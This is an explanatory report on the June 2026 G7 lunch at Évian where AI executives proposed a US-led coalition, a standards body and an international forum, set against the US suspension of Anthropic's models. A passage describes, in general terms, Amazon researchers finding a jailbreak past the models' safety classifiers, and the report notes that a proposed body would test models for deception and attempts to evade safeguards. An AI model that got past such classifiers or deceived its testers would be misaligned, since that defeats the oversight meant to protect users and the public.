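# The June 2026 G7 proposal by Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis for a US-led coalition on AI rules

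## The G7 lunch in Évian and the week before it

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains, the leaders of seven wealthy democracies and several guest countries had a closed lunch with executives from a dozen technology companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged them to form a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for artificial intelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum. All three companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly accepted that the United States could lead. No binding commitment followed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relays a report by the American broadcaster CNBC. Anthropic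 had spent the previous five days with its two newest models switched off because of a US government order.

### What the G7 is and what a lunch can decide

The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union has taken part since 1977. According to the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2026), the members have about a tenth of the world's population and about 45% of its economic output. The group is informal and has no legal existence or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency each year and sets the priorities. About sixty working groups of senior officials do the preparatory work, ministers meet on their own subjects, and the leaders' personal representatives, called "sherpas", prepare the summit.

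Leaders at a G7 working lunch cannot make law. They can agree on wording and assign work to their own ministers and officials, as they did that day in a joint statement on AI reported by techpartner.news in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Anything beyond that needs the parliaments and agencies of each country. Even so, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts members' compliance with earlier summit commitments on AI and quantum computing at 74%.

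By Kirton's count, the lunch was only the second time in 52 years that G7 leaders had met business people in a formal session of the summit itself. The first was in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy brought internet executives to Deauville. Executives have no standing in the G7, so their proposals have no effect until a government takes them up.

### Why a model that finds software flaws alarmed governments

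The trouble between Anthropic and Washington began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but refused to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first.

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of them let intruders in. A flaw does little harm until someone finds it, when defenders race to repair it before attackers can exploit it. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes the fear that attackers with such a model would win that race. *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan's (2026) reconstruction of the affair for Fortune, explains that Mythos could find unknown flaws even in open-source code that human experts had combed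 for decades, and could combine several of them into a complete attack without help. This work had previously required rare skill and a lot of time.

Banks, power companies and ministries in different countries run much of the same software, so borders give little protection against attacks on it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the administration's response to Mythos largely because of what such attacks could do to the financial system. Foreign governments also worried about being denied access to the model, because defenders need the same skill that makes it dangerous, and a country without access has to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems. Governments and businesses abroad were soon pressing Anthropic for access.

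Anthropic did give more organisations access, and officials in Washington trusted it less as a result. It began with 12 partners and added about 40 American software companies. The administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls, which are government limits on supplying technology to foreigners, even before the next model came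 out.

### From the release to the shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released that next model in two versions. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for everybody. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations, and a weaker model answered when they detected a request about hacking or most of biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had the hacking safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

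The arrangement depended on the classifiers. A technique for getting around them is called a "jailbreak", and a universal jailbreak lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The company also wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

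Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

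On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10 p.m., both models were offline for all customers worldwide.

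Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement but had not told the company to switch anything off. Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter, which Bloomberg obtained and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted in part, also covered "deemed" exports. In US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as shipping it to that person's home country, so a French citizen on a work visa in San Francisco was in the same position as a customer in Paris. Anthropic shut out Americans as well because, it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality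 in real time.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it tells a single company, in confidence, that a certain transaction now needs a licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to a model that people use over the internet was new, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it was lawful. The rules treat something as a deemed export only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. A user who reads the model's answers never sees its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. That reply conflicts with the department's own rules, which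 exclude compiled software from the definition even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Commerce had also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to citizens of every country, including allies. In July the head of its export control bureau told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

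Most of the technical detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. On 12 June the company described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Its fuller account of 30 June disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first had not mentioned. Anthropic said every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Officials maintained in their calls with the company that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but the letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics.

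If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding alone can hardly explain the order. The company's earlier disputes explain more of it. Besides the quarrel over the Glasswing list, Anthropic had an older dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business.

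### Five days of talks

Amodei reportedly spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed, and by Sunday senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that the problem should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". But officials were said to want guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think nobody can yet build. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which cites Wired, the negotiations ended on Monday 15 June with the controls still in place; Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse by Tuesday.

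Both models were still offline when the leaders sat down on Wednesday. Trump told reporters after the lunch that the negotiations were "going fine", according to *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’*, a Reuters dispatch from the summit (Holland, 2026). The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, but nobody at the table could have known that it would. For the other governments, the lesson of the week was that the Americans could shut off their most powerful technology at a moment's notice, which Euronews (2026) reported as the confirmation of an old European fear.

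### The lunch

The official theme sounded much calmer than the week had been. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives it in English in the title of *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). According to the Japanese record, the session started at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes.

French President Emmanuel Macron was the host. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) gives the summit's participants as of 13 June: Trump, Carney, Keir Starmer for the United Kingdom, Friedrich Merz for Germany and Giorgia Meloni for Italy, with Ursula von der Leyen and António Costa for the European Union. It lists a former prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, for Japan, but Sanae Takaichi attended. The partner countries were Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. A photograph published by Brookings (2026) shows the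 South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, at the lunch, and India released the text of a statement that its prime minister, Narendra Modi, made there. Amodei was at the lunch with Trump, who brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, who had taken Jassy's call, and Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

Five of the executives worked for American companies: Amodei, Altman, Hassabis (Google owns London-based DeepMind), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce. Arthur Mensch of France's Mistral AI, Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere, Robin Rombach of Germany's Black Forest Labs and Victor Riparbelli of the United Kingdom's Synthesia also attended, along with executives from Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and India's Sarvam AI. Every G7 country had at least one company represented, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)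 noted.

France was responsible for that spread. The Next Web interprets it as an effort to make the discussion look global and not purely American. The French government did not give this reason, but it fits France's other actions. France had invited the five partner countries in order to "reshape essential cooperation", in the words of the French Foreign Ministry's *G7 quelles priorités pour le sommet d’Évian*, and had involved them in preparing the summit since January. Macron had also argued for years that Europe should depend less on American technology. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported for the Associated Press on the morning of the lunch that his government had started to make civil servants give up Zoom and Microsoft Teams for a French product. Inviting only American laboratories would have served neither purpose.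 Some of the smaller firms also had an alternative to sell. Gomez told the Associated Press that Cohere wanted partnerships in all G7 countries that would guarantee customers ownership of their models and data.

Altman and Hassabis sat on either side of Trump. Across the large oval table, Macron sat between Amodei and Benioff. Reporters made much of the seating, but the quarrel it seemed to illustrate barely came up. Mensch said afterwards that nobody had addressed the suspension of Anthropic's models "head-on" and that they had discussed countries' dependence on one another's supply chains instead.

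### Where the accounts of the lunch come from

Mensch made that remark to POLITICO, which reported it in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. The meeting was closed to reporters, and no single account of it is complete.

The report that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition comes from CNBC, which cited two anonymous people with knowledge of the discussions. One of those two and a third person told CNBC that Carney had agreed. The details of what Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on come from a single source.

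Part of this has independent support. Axios' *New global order* prints key remarks by each of the three executives as quotations and says its reporter confirmed them, but does not explain how. In that version, Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body". Amodei's only confirmed words are that the leaders must "resist the temptation to splinter", which Axios took as a call for democracies to stand together against authoritarian governments. Those words are compatible with American leadership but do not mention it. The evidence is therefore stronger for Hassabis than for Amodei, and weakest for Carney.

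Altman's position is the best documented because OpenAI supplied his remarks about the forum and the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters on the record. Lehane spoke of a "coalescing" around such a forum, with the United States leading the process, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. He was describing the reception of his own employer's idea, so his account calls for some caution.

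POLITICO had the most sources, with interviews and readouts from five people who attended and detailed notes from one participant. It reported broad agreement to work together and to keep China at bay. Gomez, who was also there, described more limited agreement in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026), saying there had been a "number of proposals" and "the consensus was we need something". The two accounts are compatible, but people can agree that something is needed without agreeing on who should lead it. The official readouts do little to settle that question, since each government published mainly what its own leader had said. The accounts also differ on basic facts, with POLITICO reporting 11 chief executives and a lunch of more than two hours, and the Japanese ministry reporting 12 companies and 110 minutes. The advance reports disagree about which of two people would represent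 Sarvam.

Anthropic declined to comment to CNBC, and Google DeepMind and Carney's office did not immediately respond. CNBC therefore published its account without confirmation from the two companies behind the proposal or the government that had reportedly accepted it.

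## What Amodei and Hassabis proposed

According to one of the anonymous sources in the CNBC story by Nicol-Schwarz (2026), Amodei proposed that countries cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and "areas of intelligence". Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body, which would write agreed requirements or tests.

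Reporters learned little more than these headings. But both men also wrote about their ideas, Amodei a week before the lunch and Hassabis four weeks after it, and their texts suggest how most of the parts might work. Suppose a hospital network in a country allied with the United States wants to use a restricted model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do.

### Structured access to frontier models

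Structured access means giving chosen users access to a powerful model under certain conditions, instead of releasing it to everyone or banning it. The company keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users use the model over the internet. The company can therefore check who its users are, limit what they do, keep records and cut off anyone who breaks the terms. It loses these powers if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them and run the model without the company's permission.

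AI companies were already limiting access to some models by themselves. Anthropic had Project Glasswing, and in May OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber for security teams it had vetted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that after the summit OpenAI, hoping to avoid Anthropic's fate, agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the US government had vetted. Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on such arrangements. Quartz (2026) paraphrases his proposal as a shared framework for controlling access, but nobody has reported what he thought the framework should contain.

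The hospital network might apply for access, and its own government's cybersecurity agency would confirm that it is a real hospital operator and runs the systems it wants to examine. The company would then open an account for named security staff, lift the hacking safeguards for them and log their requests. The staff would find flaws in the patient-records system and in networked equipment such as infusion pumps, repair what they could and report the rest to the manufacturers. If someone used the account to probe another organisation's network, the company would close the account and inform both governments.

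Much of this resembles Glasswing. A coalition could add a say for the hospitals' own government and rules, known in advance, about when access can end. The hospitals had neither in the week of the summit, when Anthropic's new models were offline. A framework for vetting alone would not have helped, since the hospitals could have passed every check and still lost the model on a Friday evening. The G7 leaders discussed a similar "trusted partners" scheme at Évian, according to the Australian technology news site iTnews.

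### Chips and critical components

Companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and more to run it for customers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called chips and chip-making tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He thought China was several years behind the United States in producing the best chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He therefore thought that selling chips to China during that period would give away the US advantage when it mattered most.

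Amodei needs a coalition because an export ban works badly if only some suppliers keep it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, he proposed that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. He wanted the US export controls "expanded, tightened, and coordinated" with those of like-minded states. He called two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step and asked allied democracies to consider similar measures.

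This part would affect the hospitals only indirectly. Their country could buy chips for its own data centres without American limits, so the model might eventually run there. In return, its government would have to stop local manufacturers from selling chipmaking equipment to China, and those manufacturers would lose those sales. CNBC's source did not define "critical components", so it is unclear what else the government would have to forbid. The essay mentions only chips and the equipment for making them.

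### Cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence

The reports describe the third area least clearly, and it is the least controversial. In the essay, Amodei argued that coordinating rules on dangerous capabilities would let companies comply more cheaply, because national standards would be compatible, and would let regulators learn from each other how to measure the risks. He also wanted police and intelligence agencies to work together more closely to track misuse, such as attempts by terrorists to build biological weapons with AI.

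The hospitals would benefit from early warnings. If their staff found a flaw in a pump that hospitals in ten other countries also used, the authorities in those countries could learn of it before it became public. If criminals used AI to attack a hospital abroad, the hospitals at home could receive details of the method in the same way. Governments already share some information of this kind, so the coalition would add little unless it made the sharing faster or wider.

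Amodei's plans for intelligence go much further. Under the heading of mutual defence, he proposed that members share intelligence gathered with AI and together produce enough cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and computing capacity for classified work, which amounts to a military alliance. Nobody has reported that he proposed this at the lunch, and agreeing to exchange warnings about bioterrorism would not commit a government to it.

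### A US-led standards body

Axios confirmed that Hassabis wanted a body that "ideally works with close cooperation with the international democratic community". He told Axios in July that he had spent months describing his plan to the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposes an AI body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that American brokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Less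 capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

A laboratory would give the body a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test what the model could do in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security was at stake. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. At first it would consult the laboratories in developing the tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its maker could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted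 the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

This body would test the model, not the hospitals. From its results, their government could learn how dangerous the model was in the wrong hands and how well the safeguards held. If the government accepted those results, it would not need to run its own tests, which would keep the hospitals waiting. Hassabis did not explain whether foreign governments would see the results, help write the tests or be able to object. He wrote only that the American effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards". This is less than the "close cooperation" he had offered the democracies at lunch.

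Amodei's plan for testing is stricter. He compared frontier models to airliners and wanted the government to be able, from the start, to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) slightly overstates the difference when it describes this as a federal agency for AI, in contrast to Hassabis's industry-funded body and the international forum that Altman preferred. Amodei would also accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them, so he and Hassabis disagree mainly about how soon the tests should become binding.

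### Amodei's coalition since 2024

Amodei had been writing about a coalition of democracies for almost two years. He described the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Corr (2025) quotes at length in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. Under his plan, democracies would secure the supply chain, move quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and to offer a growing number of countries the benefits of powerful AI ("the carrot") in exchange for support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually find it better to take the bargain than to keep competing with democracies.

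Amodei repeated the main points in a statement published by Anthropic after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, saying that democracies must lead in AI and govern its supply chain. In the June 2026 essay, he still wanted to make it "more and more attractive to be part of the coalition" and less attractive to stay outside. But he added much that was not about rivalry, including common safety rules, faster approval of new medicines and help with unemployment that spreads across borders. Members would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home.

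Amodei's argument rests on how much power he expects AI to confer. He thinks it may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working on weapons, science and espionage at once. A nation without it, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing "an army of World War II Marines". A lead could also grow, since each generation of AI helps to build the next. And an autocracy that built such AI first could use it to watch and manipulate its people so thoroughly that they might never be able to overthrow it. If he is right, democracies need to stay ahead, and they are more likely to do so if they pool their chips and factories.

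Someone who expects slower progress, or thinks rivals would catch up anyway, has much less reason to accept the conclusion. Others take the danger seriously but still reject it. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the 2024 version, which Amodei called an "entente", "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a similar complaint about the 2026 version.

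In the part of his June essay about the coalition, Amodei never puts the United States in charge. He describes coordination among sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". The claim that he proposed American leadership comes from CNBC's sources. He may have taken it for granted in the essay, since the United States has most of the leading laboratories, or he may have adapted his proposal because Trump was in the room. In January he had ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he feared might abuse it, after the Chinese Communist Party. He compared their AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also turn on it. By his own reasoning, a coalition needs some way to restrain its leader, but nobody has reported that he proposed one at Évian.

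### Hassabis and the search for an international body

In February 2025 Hassabis said that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and he saw climate policy as a bad sign (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). A few months later he said that cooperation had to be international because the technology crosses every border, but he thought it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context" (The Star, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*, 2025). At Davos in January 2026 he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he had long dreamed of an AI equivalent of CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. The best scientists would work there together on the last steps in AI development. In April he was still calling for more coordination on safety, and he counted the Chinese laboratories among those who would decide the outcome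 (Fortune, 2026).

A US-led body is a step back from the international consensus Hassabis wanted, but it needs only one government to begin, and its tests would reach foreign developers who want to sell in America. Hassabis probably saw it as the version that could exist within months. He kept the larger aim, writing in July that the framework should ideally lead "the international community to reach a consensus" on the worst risks, and he did not limit that community to democracies. He and Amodei agreed at the lunch about who should lead, but CNBC's phrase "US-led coalition" covers two rather different projects. Hassabis's plan would test a Chinese frontier model and, if it passed, let it into the American market, while Amodei's coalition would try to stop China from getting the chips to build it.

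Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind by early August, not long after publishing the plan, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

### What "splinter" meant

Axios read Amodei's call to "resist the temptation to splinter" as an appeal for democracies to unite against authoritarian governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) instead reads it as a plea against differing national rules. If every country regulates AI in its own way, a company has to satisfy them all and loses the advantage of one large market. On that reading, Amodei was making the same complaint that technology companies make in the US about conflicting state laws.

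The June essay supports Axios's interpretation more strongly than Brookings's. Amodei put the coalition under the heading "Securing leadership by democracies", and most of what he wrote about it concerns adversaries, supply chains and defence. But he also wrote that coordinated safety rules would be "less burdensome to industry", which is very close to what Brookings suspects, so he evidently wanted both. The two interpretations still lead to different demands on governments. A government could join the other democracies against China and keep its own AI law, or it could adopt the common rules and continue selling to China.

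Given its timing, the remark could also be read as Amodei asking allies not to walk away. Axios places it in the context of the "rollout of advanced AI tools", and several allies had spent the previous days talking about reducing their dependence on American models. Neither Axios nor Brookings suggests this reading, and the five-word quotation is too short to confirm or rule it out.

### The charge of self-interest

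Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Meta, called the proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving". The worry is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect established companies instead of the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece directed at Amodei, compares the proposal to big drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics could never reach the market. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

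Anthropic also had more immediate reasons to favor a coalition. An agreement on access for allies would have helped it win back the foreign customers it had just lost. Restricting chip sales to China would hold back its Chinese competitors, and other companies would bear the lost sales.

Both plans contain a partial reply. Hassabis exempts every model below the frontier, and Amodei applies his tests only above a threshold of computing power, so a small company with a small model would have nothing to certify. Amodei also asked for the government to have the power to block his own company's products, but only for four kinds of risk and with protection against political favouritism. In January he had named AI companies as a danger that the public should watch. He later denied, in a statement for Anthropic, that he had advocated a ban on models with public weights, and asked for the same safety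 tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. David Sacks mocked the burden of Amodei's plan by calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

These replies work for small companies that stay small, but less well for a company that is catching up, because it would face the full cost of testing just as it became a serious competitor. Much would depend on who ran the tests. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, but most of the money would come from the industry. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his plan, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Competitors might agree because the danger is real, or because the rules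 would suit them all. Their motives are a good reason to look closely at the board, the funding and the thresholds, but they are not evidence that frontier models are safe enough to go untested.

### What the proposal left open

None of the reports from the lunch mentions a draft agreement. The two men's own texts fill some of the gaps and leave others.

| Question | Amodei, June essay | Hassabis, July framework |
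|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Like-minded democracies first, then any country that meets the coalition's standards | The United States alone at first; no procedure for others to join |
| What legal form? | Coordination among sovereign states; no mention of a treaty | A self-regulatory organisation or public-private partnership under federal oversight |
| Who pays? | No answer | Mostly the industry |
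| Who tests? | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises | The standards body, with federal agencies, the National Labs and outside auditors |
| What if a company fails? | The government can block or reverse the release | Nothing at first; later, no deployment in the US market |
| What if a state breaks the rules? | No procedure, though outsiders lose access to chips | No answer |

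The last row matters most to the hospitals. If a manufacturer in their country sold chipmaking equipment to China with the government's permission, Amodei's coalition might withhold chips, and perhaps the restricted model, even though the hospitals had done nothing wrong. He did not say who would judge the breach or whether the country could appeal. Neither man proposed a penalty for Washington if it cut off the hospitals, as it had cut off every foreign user five days before the lunch.

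## Altman's proposal for an international forum

Sam Altman was the first chief executive to speak at the lunch, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He asked for "an international forum for discussion" that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give nations a place to cooperate. These quotations come from excerpts that OpenAI released, as The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) notes, so the company chose which parts to publish.

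### Who should make the rules

Many of Altman's known remarks concerned who should be in charge. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and later said, "No single lab should be making the decisions." Stargardter's Reuters article, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, also quotes his phrase "the citizens of the free world make the rules". Altman said that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty".

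Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained how it would divide the work between governments and laboratories in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US law. The company asked Congress to require government testing of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would run the tests and recommend changes, but it could not stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint, treats CAISI's lack of power to block a release as the central question.

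Under Altman's proposal, governments would write the rules and could punish a company that hid its test results, but the company would still decide whether to release a model. Amodei wanted the government to make that decision when a model failed its tests.

Altman was also careful about sovereignty, saying that OpenAI was an American company under American law but would "recognize and deeply appreciate the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room". When the two conflict, American law takes precedence. Anthropic had obeyed the Commerce Department five days earlier, and Altman said nothing to suggest that OpenAI would have done otherwise.

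### What the forum would need

Testing standards are hard to agree on because a model's results depend so much on the test. An institute that gives a model hacking tools, a practice network and two days to break into a server will probably find far more dangerous abilities in it than one that only asks it a few questions about doing so. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what testers should therefore disclose: the exact system, the tools it could use, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks they made on the results. OpenAI also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is to turn general standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. For the standards to be "globally accepted", governments would have to rely on tests done in other countries instead of repeating them.

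Expert analysis requires people with access to unreleased models. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for a permanent legal basis for CAISI alone, along with more money, salaries that could attract AI researchers, classified computers, and staff and data from the national security agencies. A new international forum would start with none of these. OpenAI proposes to address this with a network of national institutes that would develop methods together and recognise each other's evidence.

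That would be quicker than building an international agency, but it would make impartiality harder. Much of the evidence about American models would come from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the department had just cut foreigners off from two of those models. Even a foreign government that fully trusted CAISI's engineers could wonder whether it was seeing all their findings.

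A venue for cooperation needs the least setup, since officials can just meet. To be useful in an emergency, it would also need agreed channels for warnings and some plan for responding together. OpenAI requested both in the blueprint, and also wanted legal certainty for laboratories that share threat information with competitors.

Altman had recently made stronger proposals. In February, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 8 June, nine days before the lunch, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as The Decoder reported. Reporters quoted nothing as strong from the lunch, and a discussion forum could not make anyone slow down.

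In an opinion piece for the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman again cited the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards. He now wanted the forum to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against unsafe racing. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies the main difficulty with the comparison, which is that inspectors can look at an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders see very little inside the data centres where laboratories train their models. The blueprint partly addresses this with certified assessors who would periodically examine a laboratory's security and its internal use of unreleased models. But they would work under American law and report to CAISI, so an international forum would need either its own right of entry or permission to see their reports.

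### Access in return for standards

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters after the lunch that the hope was for standards to give participating countries a route to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Heads of state who met separately with Altman at the summit repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners, Axios reported.

When Washington restricts a model because it fears who might use it abroad, a foreign government could agree to the forum's standards, for example on testing models and protecting them from theft. Washington would then have less to fear from users in that country and, roughly speaking, would let the company serve them in return. Altman made the condition explicit in July, when he wrote that the forum would make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". The trusted partners scheme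 had a similar purpose, though it was mainly about using the models for cyberdefence.

Access could also give the standards some force. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Its standards work because countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which harms their position in the financial markets. Losing access to the best AI models could have a similar effect without a treaty.

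But while a country that broke the rules would lose access to the models, the United States already has them and would not face that penalty. OpenAI also could not guarantee access to countries that followed the rules, because the US government could still cut them off, as it had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Nobody has reported that Lehane or Altman asked the government to promise not to do so.

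OpenAI would gain foreign customers from such an arrangement, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the allies wanted access too. A US-led forum that controlled access would also give one government a great deal of power. This is a more awkward problem, because in its plan of 8 June OpenAI had opposed seeing power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

### How close the proposals were

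Some news outlets treated the three men as backing a single plan. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that the heads of all three companies had called for a US-led coalition and wanted China excluded. The article compares the coalition to "a kind of NATO for AI". But its account of the closed session relied on CNBC, The Next Web and OpenAI's briefing, and CNBC had attributed the coalition proposal only to Amodei and Hassabis.

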